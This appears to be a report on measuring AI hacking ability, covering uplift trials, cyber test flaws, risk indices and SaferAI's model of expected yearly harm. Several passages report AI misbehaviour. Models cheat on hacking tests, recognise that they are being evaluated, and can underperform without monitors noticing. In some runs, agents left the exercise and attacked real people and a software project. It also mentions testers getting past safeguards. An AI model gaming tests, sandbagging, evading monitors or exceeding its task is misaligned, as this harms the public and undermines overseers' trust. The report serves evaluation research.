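The token budget also affects the time horizon, the best-known measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. AISI estimated the leading models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so any doubling time for AI hacking ability should be reported with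 the token budget used.

A score alone is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that a measure has to include spending when more spending raises the score a lot. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against spending. The expensive end shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the cheap end shows what almost anyone could. The $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest attacker tier would pay for 11 attempts on the range at $85 each. Computing costs alone would not keep such a model from amateurs, who would still need access to it and a way into the victim's network.

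Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $85 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $425. This figure usually falls at first as the token budget for each run grows, because more runs finish. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

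### A trial with human participants

In all these tests the model works alone, so they don't measure uplift. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial that compares people with and without AI. AISI commissioned one from RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of limited skill, some novices and some with a technical background, worked through challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of them could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

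The researchers generally found no statistically significant uplift from AI on the three challenges that were complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either.

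This result is weak evidence of uplift, but it doesn't show that there was none. If all 157 people had attempted the same chain and about half had finished it, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 16 percentage points. Novices made up only part of the sample, so their margin would have been wider, and an uplift of 18 points could easily be real without being statistically significant. The speed comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the average would understate how much time it saved everyone else.

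AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped less with the later steps. If the same holds outside the laboratory, AI's main effect on beginners may be to increase the number who attempt attacks, which would not show up in a measure of success per attack.

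The models' guardrails also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A determined criminal might do better. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder, although OpenAI later updated the safeguards. The trial's most serious limitation now is that it ended three months before any model finished The Last Ones, so it provides little evidence about what a novice could do by handing the whole job to a model from late 2026.

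### What makes scores too high

No one monitors or defends the network in The Last Ones, no security software blocks the model, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure the attack could be completed and gave the model its initial access. UK AISI / CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public proxy for multi-step attack ability, but say it doesn't directly estimate how often real attacks succeed.

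Even mediocre defenders could stop many attacks that take 32 steps. If each step carried an independent 2% chance that someone would notice and stop the attack, 52% of otherwise successful runs would still finish. With a 5% chance per step, 19% would finish, and the best model's 7 completions out of 10 would fall to between 1 and 2. The 2% and 5% rates are invented, since nobody has published a detection rate for the range.

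Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the model OpenAI released in September 2026, provides some evidence on stealth. On Irregular's short, self-contained challenges, Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in researching and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% in evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% in evasion. Evasion, which the range does not test, was the skill that barely improved between the two models. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring, security software and people or systems that respond during the attack.

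Contamination also inflates scores. If a flaw is public, its fix and perhaps a working exploit may have been in the model's training data, so the model may partly be remembering the answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, all of whose flaws were public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on a technology company's website. Memory may account for much of that fall, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. The model didn't rely on memory alone, because during the new test it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

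Models sometimes cheat as well. AISI found unprompted cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. The Decoder reports rates of 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating may take skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, so counting only flags can inflate a model's score. Evaluators usually address this by reading the transcripts, which gets harder as each one grows to tens of millions of tokens.

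### What makes scores too low

A test understates the ability of any model that reaches its maximum score. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set on every attempt, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept this limit partly because success rates without it were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it makes the newest ones look weaker than they are.

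The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow code execution under the usual settings, so a model that scored 60% might be close to the maximum.

AI models quickly saturate new tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench as unsaturated. In July the leading US models averaged 76.2% on it, according to The Decoder, and by September Astra had a perfect score. A saturated test can still be useful for comparing models that score below the maximum. Anthropic also used ExploitBench in September to show how far Mythos 5.1 was ahead of Claude Opus 5.

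Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best software built around a model had once raised success on a programming test by almost 40% over a basic set-up. AISI uses a simple set-up for its hacking tests, and it thinks its results for downloadable models are slightly too low because it didn't tune the set-up to them. Refusals can also lower a score, so evaluators often ask developers to switch off the safeguards of closed models. Testing without safeguards gives a better measure of a model's capability, but a worse one of what an ordinary customer could do with it.

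It is harder to correct for models recognising a test, because recognition could raise or lower their scores. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a sealed-off test environment that, despite precautions, worked out that it was at AISI, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. A model that knows this much could deliberately do badly. AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes do so when told to, but found no evidence that they did it unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform without its monitors noticing, so evaluators can't rule out hidden ability just because they haven't caught a model hiding it.

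A model might also try harder, or break more rules, if it thinks the targets are fictional. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 that compared an existing range with a new one, with the open internet available. In 10 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI couldn't establish how far the agents believed they were in a test. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI responded with tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

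### Real systems with no planted flaw

*FrontierCyber* describes a newer test that Irregular designed to avoid several of these problems at once. The model has to attack current software or an actual device, such as a phone, with many of its normal protections in place. It gets a fixed goal (such as reading a protected file), a fixed starting position and a budget. Nobody has planted a flaw or knows in advance how to reach the goal. The model proves success by finding a hidden string, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and gets credit for partial progress. In one case, the testers install an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to detect which apps are installed, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

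The open route makes models less able to rely on remembered answers, but Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is before anyone has solved it. The challenges also change as companies update their software and disclose flaws, so two models are comparable only if they take the same version of the test at the same time.

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which is a far larger sample than ten runs on one network. Irregular's results by predicted difficulty are odd, though:

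| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, and Sol did slightly worse on the "easy" challenges than on the medium or hard ones. The labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so 39% can't be taken as the share of hard real-world targets that Astra could break into. The improvement between the two models is much better evidence than the 39% figure.

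Tests of Astra seem to give conflicting results on the best-protected systems. Irregular concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's expert-led assessments found that Astra could build a complete attack on a hardened browser, escape the browser's isolation and run commands on the underlying machine. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating partly because of this evidence.

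Both findings could be right. "Hardened" has no standard definition, and the two teams may have used different targets, tools and amounts of effort. An expert-led assessment is good at showing that an attack is possible, because specialists can follow up a lead that an automated test would score as a failure. But one working attack gives no success rate, and outsiders can't easily repeat the assessment while the flaws remain secret. FrontierCyber gives a success rate under fixed conditions, but for now its hardest challenges can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes no progress unless partial results are also published. Irregular says future challenges could also require the model to reach its goal without triggering alerts.

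## Indices that rank AI models by cyber risk

An index combines several test scores into one number, so that governments and security teams can rank AI models by cyber risk without having to compare dozens of separate scores. Its developers choose the tests, decide how much each one counts, and decide whether a model gets credit for refusing to help attackers. Changing any of these choices can change the ranking, even if every test result stays the same.

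### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

The consulting firm Booz Allen published its first ranking in September 2026. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) is a plain average of two scores:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score reflects how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, where it has to read machine code without the source code. The test uses a small program in which Booz Allen planted a flaw and a large software library in real use that has a genuine, previously unseen flaw.

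The Kill Chain Attainment Score depends on how far a model gets in an intrusion into a live, defended corporate network. The seven stages run from scanning the network to gaining administrator control over all of it. Each model tries both with and without an employee's stolen credentials. It types commands one at a time on a real attacking computer, with no harness or menu of tools. Booz Allen then uses network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and the model's transcript to check what happened, so a model gets no points for merely claiming success. The firm repeated each test, but its September report doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

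These are eight of the 18 models in the original September ranking, parts of which Booz Allen later revised in an addendum:

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving between machines | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
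| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Stealing credentials | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | First access | 13 |

A model can get further in an attack and still receive a lower kill-chain score. GLM-5.2 took full control of the network and scored 47, while Claude Opus 4.8 got no further than stealing credentials and scored 50, presumably because it reached the earlier stages more reliably. A defender might still worry more about GLM-5.2, because a single takeover can be enough to cause serious harm.

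The vulnerability score is puzzling too. Booz Allen reports that American and Chinese models, both open and closed, did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. It also reports that nine leading models scored zero on the genuine flaw, but that Anthropic's best models spotted it and Mythos 5 could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm doesn't reconcile those last two statements.

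The latest ranking, from 28 October 2026, covers 30 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, having taken full control of the network in every attempt, with and without credentials. Its kill-chain score was at most 86, the highest of any American model, so the score isn't the percentage of attacks that succeed. American models took nine of the top ten places. China's GLM-5.3-Flash came seventh with a kill-chain score of 70, well above the previous Chinese best of 47.

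#### Models that refuse

In October, Booz Allen put an asterisk beside models that refused to carry out attacks unless the provider had specially authorised the tester. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack requests when the firm had no privileged account. An earlier Grok model had taken full control of the test network in September, so the newer model's refusal is weak evidence that it could not do the same. Models that refuse to attack may still help find flaws.

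If a refusal counts as zero on the kill-chain test, a model with a vulnerability score of 80 gets an index of 40. It could then rank below a much weaker model that complies. That would badly understate the danger from a customer with privileged access or a thief who had copied the model. The wording of a task also affects whether a model refuses. When Booz Allen asked for a stealthy attack in its September tests, OpenAI's general model refused, but a related model tuned for cyber work carried out the same task.

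#### What the firm left out, and what it sells

Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the index in September. When Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points more. The index doesn't show how much a harness would improve each of the other models. Booz Allen hadn't tested Chinese or downloadable models with optimised harnesses.

Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attacks. It also reports that coordinated defences cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The firm gains if customers believe that the threat is large and that its defences work. Scoring models from logs gives some protection against exaggeration, and the scores deserve more trust than the forecasts. In September the firm expected that within six months most models would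 be able to complete the whole kill chain. By late October it rated three of 30 models as having "autonomous frontier capability".

### What an average hides

Suppose an attack requires two steps, finding a flaw and using it to take over a network. Model A scores 90 on the first step and 10 on the second. Model B scores 50 on both. Both models average 50, but if the scores were probabilities of success and the steps were independent, A would complete 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of its attacks and B would complete 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

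Now suppose an expert uses each model and can always do the second step without help. The expert succeeds 90% of the time with A and 50% with B. A single number can't rank the two models correctly for both users, because B is more dangerous when a novice uses it and A is more dangerous when an expert does.

In the September ranking, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1 both had an index of 38, but Kimi K3 scored 38 on both components, while Muse Spark scored 20 for vulnerabilities and 56 for the kill chain. If the kill-chain score had counted three times as much as the vulnerability score, the top three would have been the same and Muse Spark would have stayed fourth, but Kimi K3 would have dropped to eighth. Mythos would stay first under most reasonable weightings, but the order in the middle of the table depends mostly on the weights.

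Multiplying the scores would not solve the problem, although security specialists have traditionally multiplied threat, vulnerability and impact to get risk, as Anthropic's *Attack navigator* explains. With a geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, Kimi K3 would keep its 38 and Muse Spark would fall to 33, below GLM-5.2 at 36. But the eight models with no points for vulnerability research would all get zero. One of them is Claude Sonnet 5, and zero can't be right for a model family that rivalled Mythos once it had a harness.

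Many attacks don't require a new flaw, since the attacker can get in another way, such as with a stolen password. Multiplying scores suits steps that an attacker has to complete one after another, not alternatives like these. The right formula therefore depends on the attack, and a general index has to average over attacks that work in different ways.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, includes safeguards in its index. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers in four areas, including cyber offence. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the first results, from the third quarter of 2025, describes a Capability Score, a Safety Score and an overall Risk Index. It doesn't give the formula for the Risk Index, so readers can't recalculate it with different weights. But safeguards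 evidently have a large effect on it, because the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices despite including some of the most capable models of the time.

In cyber offence, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% in a year. The top scores on three of the underlying tests rose by quite different amounts:

| Test | Top score a year earlier | Top score, 2025 | Rise |
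|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about cyberattacks (WMDP-Cyber) | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities (CyberSecEval2) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles (Cybench) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |

The 31% is the increase in the highest index recorded so far, which can never fall. It can rise even when most new models are getting safer, and the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell after early spikes. A 31% higher index also doesn't mean 31% more attacks or damage, because points on the scale don't correspond to either.

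The index rose much faster in 2026. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. The leading models improved greatly in that period, but if the new version also changed the tests or weights, some of the rise would be due to that change.

Concordia also compares models without weighting capability against safety. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In 2025 most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The frontier is less convenient than a ranking because it doesn't identify a single riskiest model, but readers can see whether a model is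 on it because of its skill or its weak safeguards.

### When the safeguards can be removed

Take a simple index that subtracts a credit for safeguards from a capability score. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Release | Capability | Safeguard credit | Index | Index without B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Through the developer's service | 90 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Downloadable weights | 60 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
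| C | Through the developer's service | 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The models rank A, B, C from most to least capable. When the index also counts safeguards, C looks the most dangerous, despite being the weakest model, and B looks the safest. But anyone who downloads B can retrain it to stop refusing, or run it without the filters its developer recommends. Without credit for those safeguards, B has an index of 60, twice that of C.

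Criminals can also get around A's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's refusals. One of Concordia's safety tests tries 31 jailbreak methods, and in 2025 only 40% of models scored above 80 on it. But A's developer can block known jailbreaks and suspend the people who use them, while B's developer can do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

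Two downloadable models show how large the credit can be. F5 (2026), a security company, gave NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra 83.68 on its security index, the fourth-best score, and gave GLM-5.2 only 46.58. Booz Allen's September index, which measures attacking ability, gave what appears to be the same Nemotron model 33 and GLM-5.2 37. For an attacker who removes the safeguards, the four-point gap on Booz Allen's index matters far more than the 37-point gap on F5's. F5's score is still useful to a company that wants to run a model in its own products with the safeguards in place.

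Concordia found in 2025 that downloadable and closed models had broadly similar safety scores. But the same score may reflect less protection in a downloadable model, because users can remove its safeguards. A cyber-risk index should probably give downloadable models no credit for refusing harmful requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, but it should already lower the model's capability score.

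### Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, using a framework it published with Concordia in 2025. A developer can routinely deploy a model in the green zone and keep monitoring it. The yellow line is an early warning, and once a model crosses it, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. The red line marks a level of risk that the framework treats as intolerable, and the developer should stop development of any model that crosses it.

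The framework considers where a model is deployed, who might misuse it and what it can do. It is nominally broader than Booz Allen's index, but laboratory tests mainly provide evidence about what a model can do. In 2025 the laboratory placed every model it tested below the yellow line for cyber offence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 because general capabilities had advanced so quickly. Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated corporate attack, so neither edition is a good guide to the leading models of late 2026.

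Zones can rate every model green if all are harmless, or red if all are dangerous, whereas a ranking always has a first and a last place. Each colour also comes with an instruction, while a rise in a model's index from 46 to 49 doesn't require anyone to act. But zones are less detailed. A model could improve a great deal without leaving the yellow zone, and two nearly identical models could fall in different zones.

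### What a ranking is good for

None of these measures gives the probability of a harmful attack or the damage it would do. Booz Allen measures what happens after somebody has decided to attack a particular network. Concordia's index partly accounts for how easily people can misuse a model, but it doesn't estimate how many will try. The Shanghai framework considers the attacker and the setting, but it gives its result as a colour rather than a probability or a sum of money. Anthropic's ARiES score includes observed or potential impact, but only as part of a rating from 0 to 100. It also can't rank models, because it rates people who misuse Claude and the techniques they use.

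A ranking can also draw attention to the wrong model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. By that standard, GLM-5.3-Flash, which placed seventh in October, may matter more than the model that placed first. People can run it on their own computers, where no provider screens their requests, and it was far better at carrying out an attack than any earlier Chinese model in the index.

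Rankings also disagree with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Booz Allen had put Mythos 34 points ahead. Both results could be correct, because the two tests used different networks and set-ups, and Booz Allen's index also includes vulnerability research. The disagreement is a good reason not to base a decision on either ranking alone.

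Still, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is easier to evaluate than risk. A ranking can also help a government decide which models should get the slow, expensive expert tests first.

Rankings can also show how much time defenders have. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On simulated networks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On the short tasks, downloadable models had been six to ten months behind closed ones at the start of 2025, but the lag had since shrunk to four or five months. If that lag holds, a hospital that learns in January what the best closed model can do has until about May or June to prepare for attackers who can download a similarly capable model.

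## Estimating the yearly harm AI adds to cyber attacks

Expected-harm models express the damage from cyber attacks in dollars per year, which a ranking of AI models by hacking ability does not show. Analysts estimate the damage once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it, and treat the difference as AI's contribution. SaferAI, a French non-profit, led one of the first systematic attempts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how the harm from each would change as AI improved.

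### Four numbers multiplied together

The basic formula has four inputs:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and $200 million of harm a year. Then AI becomes available and every input rises somewhat. The numbers are invented:

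| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly harm | $200 million | $720 million | 3.6 |

The harm rises 3.6-fold (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3.6), although none of the four inputs doubles. An experiment that compared success rates with and without AI would measure only the 1.6-fold increase in success rate.

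SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the rise among the inputs. The method credits each input with the difference it makes when the inputs change one after another, averaged over every possible order. For a product, each input's share simplifies to the logarithm of its own ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the invented example, the probability of success accounts for 37% of the rise, attempts for 32%, damage for 17% and the number of attackers for 14%.

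### Choosing the attacks and setting a baseline

The method has six steps. Analysts choose the attacks to model, break each one into its parts, estimate the harm without AI, pick tests that indicate AI's ability, ask experts how that ability would change each part, and combine the answers.

SaferAI built each scenario by combining an attacker tier, a type of target and a method of attack. It favoured combinations with a long record, dropped unrealistic ones (amateurs generally can't attack critical infrastructure), and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a real difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a random sample, and AI could raise the harm in most of them without raising it in most kinds of attack.

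Each model then lists the ATT&CK tactics that the attack needs. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. When a tactic has several possible techniques, the chance of success depends on whether the attacker can try them all. If one technique works 30% of the time and another works 40% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both succeeds 30% + 40% − 12% = 58% of the time. An attacker who has to choose one succeeds 30% or 40% of the time, depending on the choice.

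The baseline is the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI. SaferAI's published example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. It assumes ten gangs of about ten people each, at tier OC3, who copy a firm's data and then encrypt it. The five hardest steps, with their chances of success, are: getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining wider permissions (70%), moving to other machines (65%) and encrypting the data (80%). A gang gets through all five 11% of the time, and four easier steps lower that to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Roughly 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging about $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack and brings the average cost to about $0.8 million. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, the yearly harm is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or $102 million.

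Murray and colleagues had to piece these inputs together from security vendors, government agencies and press reports, which often disagree. Two firms that track ransoms estimate that around 30% of victims pay, while a survey by the security company Sophos put the share at 56% or more. Data on the success rates of individual attack steps are even scarcer, because attackers reveal little, and what they do reveal is mostly about attacks that worked.

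As a sanity check, the team scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all of the roughly 3,000 people it thought were doing this work. That gave $600 million a year, compared with recorded payments of $813 million in 2024. The figures are fairly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model, and the check doesn't test the recovery costs that make up the rest.

### From a test score to a change in risk

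Nobody can directly observe how a better AI model would change these inputs, so SaferAI used test scores as key risk indicators. It looked for realistic, widely trusted tests that models had not yet saturated and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. It chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 candidates and linked each input to one of them. BountyBench, which uses real flaws, helps estimate inputs such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting in. Cybench, which uses competition puzzles, helps estimate inputs such as the chance of moving between machines and the size of the ransom.

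SaferAI had to improvise to turn a benchmark score into an input. The method describes an AI model by the hardest task it can solve and assumes it can solve every easier one, but real models solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones. The best BountyBench agent in the study, based on OpenAI's o3, had found five flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This credits the agent with 12 easy tasks it hadn't solved and ignores three hard ones it had solved.

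### Asking the experts

SaferAI then asked cybersecurity specialists to judge what each level of ability would mean for a real attack. It approached 43, and nine took part. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts first answer alone, then see the panel's answers and reasons and revise their own. Between the two rounds, SaferAI added a discussion led by superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events).

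A typical question was how likely an OC3 gang would be to get into a small firm's network if its AI model could solve a given task and all easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. There were 50 questions, one for each combination of ten inputs and five levels of ability.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the imagined AI improved. They disagreed partly about what keeps newcomers out of ransomware. Some thought the main obstacle was joining an established operation, which AI doesn't make easier. The LockBit gang, for example, asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old ransomware code, especially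 in countries with weak law enforcement, but victims might not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. The panel was also unsure whether an AI model that is good at coding would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

Some answers were careless or inconsistent. One expert gave a value one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Experts whose guesses were far from everyone else's had reason to give wide ranges, but not all did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38.

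### Combining the answers

SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each answer, then used Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing values at random many times and looking at the spread of the results. For each draw, SaferAI picked one expert, took a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. In the invented example, one draw might give 90 attackers, 40 attempts each, a 6% chance of success and $4 million of damage per success, or $864 million. The next might give 130 attackers, 15 attempts each, a 9% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, or about $176 million.

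A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows from each node to the ones it affects. In SaferAI's network, the arrows lead from the benchmark scores through the attack steps to the yearly harm. An analyst can enter a higher score and get a new estimate of harm without consulting the experts again.

The shape of the distributions also affects the results. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b* and peaks at the most likely value *m*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, so a high maximum can raise the mean well above the most likely value.

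### Results of the nine models

SaferAI estimated the harm at two levels of AI ability. The lower level was the best AI of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the o3 agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The higher level was an imagined AI that could reliably solve everything in both tests. At the 2025 level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios:

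| Attack | Tier | Target | Harm with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with valuable data | Up |
| Stealing login details to sell | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Up |
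| Ransomware | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| Ransomware | OC3 | Large firms | Down |
| Power cut | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Up |
| Power cut | OC4 | An electricity company serving several states | Up |
| Espionage | OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Down |

The harm generally rose again at the higher level. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single input drove the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, partly because more attacks attract more police attention.

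The published estimates for ransomware against small firms give an idea of the size of the changes. Multiplying the most likely value of each input gives the following totals, which are rough but comparable with the $102 million baseline:

| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
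| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

As in the invented example, several modest increases multiply into a large one. Even the highest total is below $1 billion, and it is spread over hundreds of attacks. But the scenario covers only ten gangs, and SaferAI warns that its nine narrow scenarios can't be added up to estimate the change in global cyber risk.

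The full simulation shows how uncertain these totals are. At the 2025 level, the most likely total was $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that solves both tests, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million isn't comparable to the baseline, even though the two figures are close. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which can lie far below the average. In nearly all of the nine scenarios, the uncertainty grew as the AI improved. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

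#### Which steps AI helps with

In their summary, Murray and colleagues name three tactics that AI helped most: getting in, running malicious code, and "Impact", the step that does the damage. Their detailed analysis adds gaining wider permissions and moving between machines. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios. Getting in was among the most important contributors in many of them, but its estimated probability fell in some.

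Such results could help defenders decide where to spend money, but the best choice may change as AI improves. In the human experts' estimates for small-firm ransomware, most of the rise in attackers' success at the 2025 level came from gaining wider permissions, and little came from moving between machines. At the higher level, the steps contributed more evenly. A firm that prepared only for the steps AI already helps with could therefore neglect steps that AI may help with later.

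#### Attacks on the power grid

The two power-cut scenarios also examine whether AI leads attackers to take on bigger targets. One utility serves about 500,000 customers and the other 7 to 9 million. The estimates for the larger utility suggest a threshold between the AI of 2025, which could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, and an AI that solved both tests, which probably could.

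The number of attackers who target large utilities grew relative to the number who target small ones, especially between the 2025 level and the higher one. But successful attacks rose less against large utilities than against small ones, so AI may lead more attackers to try large utilities without helping them succeed as much there. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear shift to bigger targets. The number of gangs attacking large firms hardly changed, while the number attacking small ones rose.

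### Language models in place of experts

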